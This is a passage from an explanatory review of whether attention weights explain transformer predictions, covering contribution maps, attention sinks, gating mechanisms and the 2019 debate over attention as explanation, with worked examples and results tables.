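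The order largely held on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, except in DeepSeek-7B when they masked high-ranked tokens. It was less stable when they ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer. With that ranking, contribution weights still led in most conditions, but the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B were erratic.

More importantly, the main test excluded attention sinks, which the experimenters identified as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the marker that opens the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the softmax weight on average but makes only 14% of the contribution. In an appendix test where sinks can also be masked, masking the tokens with the highest softmax weights makes the model collapse immediately, while masking those with the highest contribution weights damages it more gradually. Cunningham and Muça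 Cirone count this against softmax weights because sinks carry almost no meaning. But under the test's rule, the most faithful measure is the one whose top tokens cause the most damage when masked, so softmax weights are more faithful in this version. The main result is good evidence about ordinary tokens but shouldn't be extended to sinks.

The masking method also favors contribution measures somewhat, because it zeroes exactly the terms they describe. Removing the tokens from the softmax instead might give a different order. And because the scores are averages over many positions, the experiments test whether a token is important to the text in general, not whether the map for one particular answer is right.

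### Naming the output

Contribution weights explain a layer's output vector, but people usually want an explanation of the network's answer. Suppose the readout in the three-item example uses only the first coordinate of y. The items then contribute 1, −0.8 and 0 to an answer score of 0.2. Item 3 contributes nothing to the score, even though its contribution weight is 0.96. If the readout used only the second coordinate, the contributions would be 0, 0 and 1, and item 3 would account for the whole score. Both maps are correct, but they explain different outputs, so anyone presenting a contribution map must state which output it explains.

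When the readout is linear, the split is exact. A linear readout computes a score as w · y + b, where w is a fixed vector and b a fixed number. Substituting the weighted sum for y gives

w · y + b = Σ α_i (w · v_i) + b

Each item contributes α_i (w · v_i), and b belongs to no item. If w · v_i is zero, item i contributes nothing, however large its weight, as Lopardo and colleagues observe about their one-layer classifier. Removing item 3 still raises the first-coordinate score from 0.2 to 0.22, because the other items gain its weight.

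For a choice between two answers, the natural output to explain is the difference between their scores, (w_a − w_b) · y. An item that raises both scores equally does not affect the choice, although it would look important on a map for either score alone. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use such a difference to study how models choose between singular and plural verb forms.

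*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applied the linear split to language models by summing each position's contribution to the predicted word's score over all layers. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used it to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer depends on the meaning of a passage rather than on matching words. Their example has two heads that read from "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki", a person's name. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0 to the score for "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

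For each head, Gema and colleagues compared the contribution from the passage containing the answer with the contribution from an average stretch of the remaining text. They ranked the heads by this comparison and disabled the top ones by replacing their queries with an average query. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. When they ranked the heads by the same comparison using softmax weights instead of contributions, disabling the top 50 reduced the score only to 0.148.

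Disabling heads that raise the score of the right answer does not always have this effect. When Gema and colleagues disabled such heads whose contributions came mainly from outside the passage, performance stayed close to normal. Choosing heads by contribution worked better than choosing them by softmax weight in three of the six models, about equally well in two, and worse in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, disabling 20 heads chosen by softmax weight reduced the score to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by contribution reduced it only to 0.369. Because these experiments rank heads, they support the map of a single head only indirectly.

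### Readouts that are not linear

If the readout is nonlinear, there may be no unique way to divide the score among the items. Suppose the readout takes the first coordinate and replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do between layers. The score is still 0.2. If we add item 1's term first, the score rises from 0 to 1, and adding item 2's term then lowers it to 0.2, so the items get credits of 1 and −0.8. If we add item 2's term first, the score stays at 0 until item 1's term raises it to 0.2, so item 1 gets 0.2 and item 2 gets 0. Both divisions add up to 0.2, and nothing in the network makes one preferable to the other.

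Most transformers normalise the summed outputs of their components, dividing the sum by a measure of its size, before computing scores for possible next words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the scores as a linear function of the sum, but this normalisation is not linear. Yu and Ha note that a split into items can be carried through a linear map but not directly through a normalisation.

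Suppose the readout divides y by its length and then takes the first coordinate. The length of (0.2, 1) is about 1.02, so the score is about 0.20. The usual shortcut is to treat the length as a constant, which gives the three items contributions of 0.98, −0.78 and 0. These add up to the score, but they don't show what would happen without item 3. Removing its term leaves (0.2, 0), which has a length of 0.2, so the score rises to 1. Item 3 therefore lowers the score by about 0.8 through the normalisation alone, even though the map shows its contribution as 0.

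Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They calculated each attention head's contribution to the score of the correct next token with the divisor held constant, then subtracted the head's output and recalculated the divisor. Over 1,000 texts, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. They then replaced the model's normalisation steps with fixed scaling, one at a time, retraining it briefly after each replacement. The resulting model had exactly zero error and a prediction loss of 3.08, slightly above the 3.01 of a model given the same extra training with its normalisation intact. The same arithmetic applies to the items within a head, since their terms also pass through the final division.

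Methods that trace a score back through a whole transformer rely on similar shortcuts. Arras and colleagues compare several whose contributions add up to the score, apart from some fixed offsets. To make the contributions add up, these methods treat the normalisation's divisor as a constant, and some also treat the softmax weights as constants. When the weights are held constant, an item gets credit for its value but not for the key that helped determine its weight. One variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product α_i v_i equally between the weight and the value, and passes the weight's half back to the query and keys. The equal split is a convention, and a different split would produce a different map of the same computation.

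## What do the weights mean when the network can suppress what it retrieves?

Softmax weights add up to one even when no stored item is relevant to the query. If a story is about John and the question is about a football that nobody mentions, the sentences about John still share the full weight, and their weighted average goes to the readout. A network can learn to reduce the effect of this irrelevant content by putting the spare weight on an attention sink, or by passing what it retrieves through a gate, a learned multiplier that lets a signal through in full, in part or not at all. Either way, the weights on the map add up to one, however little of the retrieved content gets through.

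### Where the spare weight goes

In most language models the sink is the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that this token often takes the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and similar models. In BERT the sinks are markers such as the separator token, and in vision models they are patches of plain background. Su and colleagues call a token a sink only if its weight is out of proportion to what it contributes, not just large.

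Some tasks force a softmax network to form a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task built around a trigger token, any softmax model with a low error must have a strong sink at every position except the trigger. The trained single-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at those positions. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, did about as well with almost no weight there. This explains why sinks are so common, but not how a given model produces them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces all of them.

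### A null item works as a gate

Suppose the running example gains a fourth item with a value of 0 and a score of ln 90, or about 4.5. The exponentials are now 6, 3, 1 and 90, so this null item takes 0.9 of the weight and the other three weights fall to a tenth of their earlier values.

| Item | Value v_i | Weight | Contribution | Effect of including it, y − y₋ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
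| 2 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.01 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| Null | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −3.15 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.35 | |

The answer falls from 3.5 to 0.35. The null item contributes nothing, yet removing it restores 3.5, a change more than ten times as large as removing any other item would cause. A contribution map leaves the null item blank, so it doesn't show why the answer is so small. A weight map shows mostly the null item, but doesn't show that its value is zero.

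The null item also makes contributions a better guide to removal effects, which they predicted poorly in the original example. When an item is removed, nearly all of its weight now goes to the null item, whose value is zero, so contributions and removal effects agree to within 0.01. A contribution map of the ordinary items is therefore a fairly good guide to removal effects in a head with a strong sink whose value is close to zero.

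The factor of a tenth comes from a general identity. If the null item has score b, the weight of an ordinary item i is

exp(s_i) / (exp(b) + Σ_j exp(s_j)) = α_i × σ(log Σ_j exp(s_j) − b)

Here α_i is the item's weight without the null item, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator on the left by Σ_j exp(s_j) gives the right side. In the example, the sigmoid's input is ln 10 − ln 90, or about −2.2, and its output is 0.1. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove the identity in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also treats a sink as an implicit gate. The sigmoid factor is the same for every ordinary item, so it doesn't change their ranking.

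This gate responds to the sum of the exponentials, which isn't quite the same as relevance. If the store held 900 items that each scored 0, the sum would be 900 and the gate would open to 0.91, although no item matched the query well. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a small language model to find the right document among as many as 10,000, and let the threshold b rise with the logarithm of the number of documents. Even so, in the largest collection, training with a sink only raised accuracy on web search questions from 0.2% to 2.5%. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the collection raised it to about 17%. A sink scales every document's weight equally, so it can't raise the right document's weight relative to the others.

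Some models have a built-in null item. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned sink score with no value attached. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the model discards the sink's share of the softmax weight before weighting the values and doesn't rescale the rest. Wang (*Abstention and Noise Filtering*, 2026) found that the discarded share in gpt-oss-20b averaged 48% in the twelve layers that attend only to a nearby window of text and 34% in the twelve that attend to the full text.

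A widely used implementation of the model returns weights only for the real tokens, so they add up to less than one, and the missing part is the sink's share. A plotting script that rescales each row to add up to one would erase the only sign that the head had suppressed its output. Wang also found six layers that still put 9% to 17% of their weight on the first token, but in those layers the token's value vector was at least as long as a typical one. A bright first token there probably does contribute something.

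### Do sinks only absorb weight?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively suppress information. The usual account treats them only as passive stores, with values so short that a head that puts its weight on one outputs almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value points partly against the values of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' values have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. When they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. If the token only held spare weight, shrinking its already small value should have done little harm.

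They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than the full weight. The same thing happens in the running example if the null item has a value of −0.5 instead of 0. The ordinary items average 3.5, so the answer reaches zero when the sink's weight is 0.875. At 0.9 the answer is −0.1, and more weight on the sink moves it further from zero. If the null item's value were exactly 0, the answer would keep shrinking until the sink had all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that many small weights on tokens with similar values add up to an unwanted drift, which the sink cancels. When they set the sink's value to zero, the weakest head outputs all moved into the range of directions where most ordinary values lie, which supports this explanation.

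Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Setting those values to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing attention to the sink disrupted it much more. The null item in the table behaves the same way. The second kind had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting those values to zero changed the representation substantially. Su and colleagues' definition of a sink would exclude the broadcasting tokens, yet both kinds appear as the same bright stripe on a weight map.

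The two views overlap, because a sink with a value of zero also suppresses information, as the null item shows. It is unclear how often a sink also cancels part of what remains. The perplexity test changed 29 layers at once, so it shows that the sink's values matter somewhere in Llama, but a minority of heads with broadcasting sinks could have caused the rise. The opposing directions are better evidence of cancellation, though with an average cosine of −0.2, the cancellation could be slight in many heads. Determining what a particular sink does requires looking at its value.

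### Gates on the output, the values and the pairs

An explicit gate can suppress what the network retrieves, as a sink does, but without taking up any weight. Designs differ in what the gate depends on and what it multiplies.

| Gate | Depends on | Multiplies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gate | The query | The weighted sum y | Turn the whole read down for some queries |
| Value gate | The item | The value v_i | Turn an item down for every query |
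| Query–item gate | Both | The term α_i v_i | Turn an item down for some queries and not others |

An output gate scales a head's output without changing its softmax weights, so the weight map looks the same whether the gate is open or shut. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a head that puts 45% of its weight on the first token while the gate multiplies the head's output by nearly zero. Training with the gate does change the weights, because the network no longer needs a sink. In a language model with 15 billion parameters, training with the gate reduced the first token's average weight from 46.7% to 4.8%.

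Gating may not remove every bright stripe. In a vision model that Fesser and colleagues trained, an output gate reduced sinks with near-zero values from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 per image to 3.80. A stripe in a gated model is therefore more likely to mark a real contribution.

The gate in the language model multiplies each coordinate of the output separately. Every item's term gets the same multipliers, but the gate can still affect items differently because their terms differ across coordinates. In the earlier example, four items have equal weights and terms of (2, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). A gate that shuts the first coordinate and opens the second leaves only the fourth item's term. A contribution map should therefore apply the gate to each term before reducing that term to a number.

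No gate that depends only on the query and the finished sum can correct a bad mixture of items. Yu and Ha prove this with two stores, one holding the values u and −u and the other 2u and −2u, with every item weighted by a half. Both sums are zero, so the gate must return the same result for both. A query–item gate that passes the first item and blocks the second would return u/2 from one store and u from the other.

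### Which weights to draw

With a gate g_i on each item, the output is Σ α_i g_i v_i. The numbers α_i g_i generally don't add up to one. Call their total Z = Σ α_i g_i, and suppose it is above zero. Multiplying and dividing each term by Z gives

Σ α_i g_i v_i = Z Σ (α_i g_i / Z) v_i = Z Σ α̃_i v_i

The new weights α̃_i = α_i g_i / Z do add up to one. Wang and Yu and Ha both derive this decomposition, which splits the gates' effect into a change in the items' relative shares and a change in the strength of the whole read. Suppose the gates on the original three items are 0.5, 1 and 0.

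| Item | Value v_i | Weight α_i | Gate g_i | α_i g_i | Rescaled α̃_i | Contribution α_i g_i v_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |

A map of α_i makes item 1 twice as bright as item 2, although they contribute equally, and it shows some weight on item 3, which contributes nothing. The rescaled weights α̃_i correct both errors but discard Z. If another query produced the same softmax weights with gates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0, the rescaled map would look exactly the same, but the answer would be 0.3 instead of 3. Of the three quantities, only α_i g_i shows both the items' relative shares and how much of the read the gates let through. All maps of a gated network should therefore use one colour scale, because plotting software that stretches each map to its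 own maximum also hides differences in the total.

In general, a weight map should show the number that multiplies each item's value. If the network itself divides by Z, that number is α̃_i. When the gate depends only on the item, we can instead treat g_i v_i as the value and α_i as the weight, since α_i(g_i v_i) = (α_i g_i)v_i. This choice changes the weight map but not the contribution map.

An item can affect the answer even when its gate is shut. Item 3 in the table is now a null item with a weight of 0.1, and removing it would raise the answer from 3 to 3.33. The removal formula still works if g_i v_i replaces v_i, provided the gates on the other items stay the same. A map of α_i g_i therefore correctly shows what went into the sum, but an item that is blank on the map may still have lowered the answer.

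### Abstaining and filtering

Wang's experiments show how much trained networks rely on each kind of suppression. He distinguished abstention, where a head puts weight on nothing, from noise filtering, where the network weakens a value because of what it contains. For abstention, he used a learned sink score like the one in gpt-oss. For filtering, he used two kinds of value gate. The norm gate opens for values with large norms, and the projection gate opens for values that point in a learned direction. He trained language models of four sizes on the same educational web text and repeated each main comparison with three random seeds.

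| Parameters | Reduction in loss from a sink score | Further reduction from a projection gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

These gains are small relative to the loss, which was between 3.0 and 4.2. Wang concludes that the benefit of gating comes almost entirely from abstention in the smallest models, and that filtering contributes as much as abstention by 350 million parameters. The growth in filtering looks fairly reliable, but the last figure for abstention doesn't, because the three seeds gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. The weight on the null item grew from 12% in the smallest models to 54% in the largest. In the largest models, a map rescaled over the real tokens would therefore make them look, on average, more than twice as bright as they should.

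The models without a built-in null item used the first token as one. At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6.0% of its weight on the first token and shrank that token's value to 0.42 of the usual length. With a sink score, the weight on the first token fell to 0.5% and its value returned to normal length. The model with only a projection gate put 7.1% of its weight on the first token but left the value at an ordinary length, because the gate suppressed it. Multiplying the weight by the length of the stored value exposes many sinks, but it would miss this one unless the calculation also included the gate.

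Wang then added noise, taken from the values of unrelated texts, to the shortest quarter of the values in each head. With a moderate amount of noise, the loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary model, 0.021 in the model with a sink score and 0.042 in the model with a norm gate. Their weights on the corrupted items were 36%, 20% and 44%, respectively. The weights alone would overstate how exposed the model with the norm gate was. It put the most weight on the corrupted items, but the gate blocked much of what it retrieved, and its loss rose less than half as much as the ordinary model's.

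Doubling the dose reversed this result. The loss rose by 4.40 with the norm gate and by 2.63 without it, because the noise had made the values long enough to open the gate. Like a plain weight map, a map of α_i g_i can mislead about the effect of an edit, since the edit can change the gate as well as the weight. These tests used one trained model of each type, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

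### A gate for each query and item

Yu and Ha's method, Warrant, uses the query–item gate. A small network takes the query and the item's key and outputs a gate value between 0.05 and 1. The gate starts close to 1 and learns only from the task error, without labels for which items to let through. Yu and Ha tested it on HotpotQA, a question set that labels the sentences supporting each answer. The network had to rank up to eight candidate sentences, some of them distractors. Hard distractors are more difficult to tell from supporting sentences than random ones are.

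| | Supporting sentences | Hard distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight without gates | 0.0129 | 0.0136 | 0.0194 |
| Mean gate | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The weights alone slightly favoured the distractors, so a weight map would have been a poor guide to the evidence. The gates clearly favoured the supporting sentences. Multiplying the two rows would rank the supporting sentences above the distractors, but the rows come from separately trained networks, so the product is only suggestive. Yu and Ha also print the weights, the gates and their products side by side for one question. This is a good format because readers can see whether a low weight or the gate made an item faint.

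The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a supporting sentence always comes first, rose only slightly with gating, from 0.9111 to 0.9141. That increase is smaller than the variation between training runs, although the gated network did better in four of five matched runs. The gates had learned to distinguish supporting sentences from distracting ones, but the rest of the network could apparently make most of those distinctions without them.

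A gate may not need to change the total strength of the read to be useful. Wang tried a norm gate that rescaled the weights to add up to one, and training left it almost fully open, with no measurable benefit. But when Yu and Ha compared five kinds of control on one example from each of five types of task, the rescaled gate did best on three of them. The difference may come from the tasks, since a language model has many heads that may have nothing useful to contribute at a given token, whereas a network that ranks candidates mainly has to compare them.

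A low gate doesn't always mean that the network has learned to block an item. During training, the gradient for an item's gate is proportional to the item's contribution α_i v_i, so the gate of an item with a tiny weight gets almost no gradient and may stay wherever the shared parameters put it. A map of the gates alone would give this item the same prominence as one that the network had learned to block. A high product α_i g_i doesn't make an item evidence either. In a separate test on retrieved passages, Yu and Ha found that these products added up to 0.70 for passages without supporting facts and 0.24 for those with them. Setting the first group's terms to zero improved the ranking slightly, so the gates had let through material that hurt it.

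## What happened when attention weights were tested as explanations?

By the late 2010s, researchers often printed attention heat maps beside a network's predictions as explanations, usually without testing them. Four groups tested them in 2019 and disagreed about what the results meant. Much of the dispute was over whether a network's weights can explain its answer if other weights would have produced the same answer.

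The four groups studied similar networks. An encoder turns each word of a text into a vector, which supplies the word's value and determines its score for the softmax. The encoder is usually recurrent and reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector carries information about the words around it. If the task involves a single text, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, the query is a learned vector that stays the same for every text. If the task also includes a question, the query comes from the question.

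### Do heavily weighted words matter more?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared each word's weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the prediction when they removed the word. For each text, they calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on a little over two-thirds of the pairs. They tested networks with recurrent encoders and, for contrast, networks whose encoders process each word separately. Ranges in the table cover the different classes of text.

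| Task | Weight and gradient, recurrent | Weight and gradient, separate words | Weight and removal, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

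Part of the gap between the two encoders comes from how Jain and Wallace calculated the gradient. They held the weights fixed, so when the encoder treats words separately, a change in word i affects the prediction only through α_i v_i. The gradient is then α_i times the readout's response to the change in v_i, so ranking words by gradient tends to resemble ranking them by weight. But removing a word doesn't hold the weights fixed, and the correlation between the weights and the effect of removal was also higher when the encoder treated words separately, by about 0.375 on average. The gradient calculation therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, which Jain and Wallace suspected arises because a recurrent encoder mixes the words before the network weights them.

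The bAbI rows are harder to interpret because the networks that treated words separately had high correlations but were markedly worse at answering questions. The recurrent network also got only 48% of the two-fact questions right.

Jain and Wallace considered whether the many unimportant words in a text could have lowered the correlations by adding noise. They argued that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and removal effects, but on most tasks those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with the weights. They conceded that the weights might still identify the top few words correctly. Low correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because weights, gradients and removal effects measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that even the usual criteria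 for faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations differently.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They kept the encoder's output fixed, set selected weights in the final attention layer to zero, and rescaled the others to add up to one. This is the removal test from the algebra of a single read, and it doesn't require the weights to explain anything about the original words. They used four datasets with five or ten classes each. In half of their networks, attention first combined words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector. In the other half, a single attention layer combined all the words directly.

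When Serrano and Smith removed one item at a time, the results partly supported the weights as explanations. Removing the item with the largest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random item did, and most of the exceptions were near-ties in weight. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often about equally small. In the recurrent networks that weighted sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these networks typically weighted ten or fewer sentences. They partly explained it by suggesting that several sentences can each be enough to identify the class.

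They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, the weights, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. The last two are simple to interpret here because the readout is linear up to its final softmax. If the weights are treated as free variables, the gradient is proportional to u · v_i, where u is the direction that favours the predicted class over the others. The product is therefore proportional to α_i(u · v_i), which is the item's contribution to the decision.

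In every network with an encoder, texts where removing items by gradient changed the prediction sooner than removing them by weight outnumbered texts where the reverse happened by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by contribution, the product of weight and gradient, often needed slightly fewer removals still. In all 24 networks, contribution was also better than weight at finding a single item whose removal changed the prediction, while gradient alone was worse than weight in 14 of them. So weight and gradient both carry information about the decision, and their product is the best guide to a single decisive item.

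In recurrent networks that attended directly to hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of the words before the prediction changed. They needed far fewer removals when the encoder used only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. In that last case, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

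### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's other experiments changed the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. One of their examples is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gives "waste" a large weight and scores the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, with the largest on "was", that also gives 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

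Jain and Wallace repeated this across the datasets. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for questions. They often found maps nearly opposite to the original, even when the original had one very bright word. The main exception was hospital records that the network labelled as showing diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction considerably. They suggested that a few words in these records are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the network doesn't attend to them.

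A large change in the weighted sum can produce only a small change in the prediction. If the original prediction is 0.01, the readout's score was about −4.6 before the sigmoid squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. Any score below about −3.9 gives a prediction within 0.01 of the original. New weights could push the score down to −20, and the test would still count the two predictions as equal. This makes it easy to find alternative weights for confident predictions.

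Shuffling the weights also has little effect if the values are similar, and none if they are identical. Moving a total weight of τ from some items to others changes y by at most τD, where D is the largest distance between two values. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes follow-up work that found roughly this in recurrent networks, where all the words had about the same influence on the prediction.

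But even if the values differ and the weighted sum must stay exactly the same, there can be many possible sets of weights. Suppose we add δ_i to each weight. The weights must still add up to one and y must not change, so

Σ δ_i = 0 and Σ δ_i v_i = 0

If the values have d coordinates, the second condition is d equations, making d + 1 in total for n unknowns. At least n − d − 1 independent changes therefore satisfy them all. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds that softmax weights are always positive, so they all stay positive after a small enough change in any of these directions.

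Even when different sets of weights give the same output, some individual weights can be fixed. In the running example, the values are 5, 5 and −10, and the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of 3.5. With n = 3 and d = 1, there is one free direction, which moves weight between items 1 and 2. For example, weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 also give 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5. Item 3's weight must stay at 0.1, because any other weight would change the output.

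The new weights would also change how much the answer depends on each item. With the original weights, removing item 1 changes the answer by 2.25 and removing item 2 changes it by 0.64. With the new weights, these effects are swapped. Each map ranks items 1 and 2 correctly for its own computation, so the second map is a worse explanation of the first computation than the original map is. The second map shows only that the answer could be 3.5 without item 1 having twice the weight of item 2.

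The weights can vary even more freely if the readout reduces y to a single score w · y. Then only Σ δ_i (w · v_i) has to be zero, which is one equation instead of d, so at least n − 2 independent changes to the weights leave the prediction the same. The IMDB reviews average 179 tokens, and a review of that length has at least 177 such changes. By contrast, BERT's values have 64 coordinates, so the n − d − 1 result guarantees an alternative only for texts of at least 66 tokens.

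Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer. Effective attention removes the peak at the separator token in the middle layers, which fits the evidence that this token is often an attention sink.

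In the running example, the effective weights are 0.117, 0.117 and −0.233. They reproduce the answer of 3.5 and usefully give item 3 a negative sign. But they are the same whether the original weights of items 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.6, because the result of the subtraction depends only on the output. Effective attention gets a unique set of weights by discarding the difference between items 1 and 2, although removing item 1 has a very different effect from removing item 2. Its weights can also be negative and needn't add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which gives a unique set of weights that form a probability distribution. But choosing one of many equivalent sets can't by itself show which set the network used.

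The count of free directions also leaves out how the weights are computed. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a transformer head computes a set of weights for every token at once, with all the scores coming from products of queries and keys. If the keys have d_k coordinates, the table of scores has a rank of at most d_k, so its rows can't all vary independently. Alternative weights that work for each token separately may therefore be impossible to produce together with queries and keys of that size. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues implied, though still not unique in general.

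### Could the network have produced those weights?

This was also an early objection to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions from the altered weights. They argued that attention weights are "not a primitive", meaning that an experimenter can't set them freely, because the network computes them with parameters it learned together with the encoder and the readout. To give the running example weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a network would need a different query or different keys, and changing the parameters behind those would affect its answers to other queries too. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any one network would produce them all.

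Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. Their experiment is still useful despite this objection. Setting weights by hand is a legitimate way to test how the readout responds to them, just as removing an item is. It misleads only when someone treats the new weights as a rival explanation of the original prediction.

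Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a map can be an explanation without being the only possible one. They found it unsurprising that 179 weights can combine in many ways to produce one number. Some of these combinations simply shift weight to a substitute word. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that in examples like this the altered weights select another word of the right type. Here the story contains the answer twice, so a network could get "garden" from either sentence.

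This argument answers an objection to attention maps, but it is not evidence that a particular map is faithful. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which highlights sentences in legal cases, relies on the argument, but the support for its maps comes from checking how the predictions change without the most heavily weighted sentences. Showing one map may also be inadequate if alternative explanations matter to the user. Jain and Wallace thought a network with several plausible explanations should highlight them all, but accepted that others might settle for one sufficient explanation.

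To get a baseline for judging how different the altered weights were, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights were surprisingly similar across runs on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes. A large difference between an altered map and the original is therefore less remarkable for those records. This variation makes one map a poor basis for conclusions about the task, but each map could still be faithful to the network that produced it.

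In another test, they took the weights from the recurrent network and made a simpler network, which processes each word separately, use them in both training and testing. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
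| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights are clearly not arbitrary, since they helped the simpler network on all four tasks, even more than the weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this result to mean that the weights measure how important words are in a way that doesn't depend on one model.

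The test is weaker evidence about how the recurrent network used the words. That network had processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so they can carry information that the simpler network couldn't get from separate words. Suppose the recurrent network classified a review as favourable from its context and then put its weight on positive words. The simpler network would do well with those weights even if other words had produced the recurrent network's prediction, so its success would show that the weights were useful for the task, but not that they were faithful to the original computation.

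The last row of the table comes from adversaries, which are complete networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to predict like the original while attending differently. The objection that no network produced the hand-set weights doesn't apply to adversaries, because each one produces its own weights. On all four tasks, they found adversaries with F1 scores close to the original's but substantially different weights. The average difference from the original weights was between 0.405 and 0.514 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, while the predictions differed from the original's by 0.036 or less on average.

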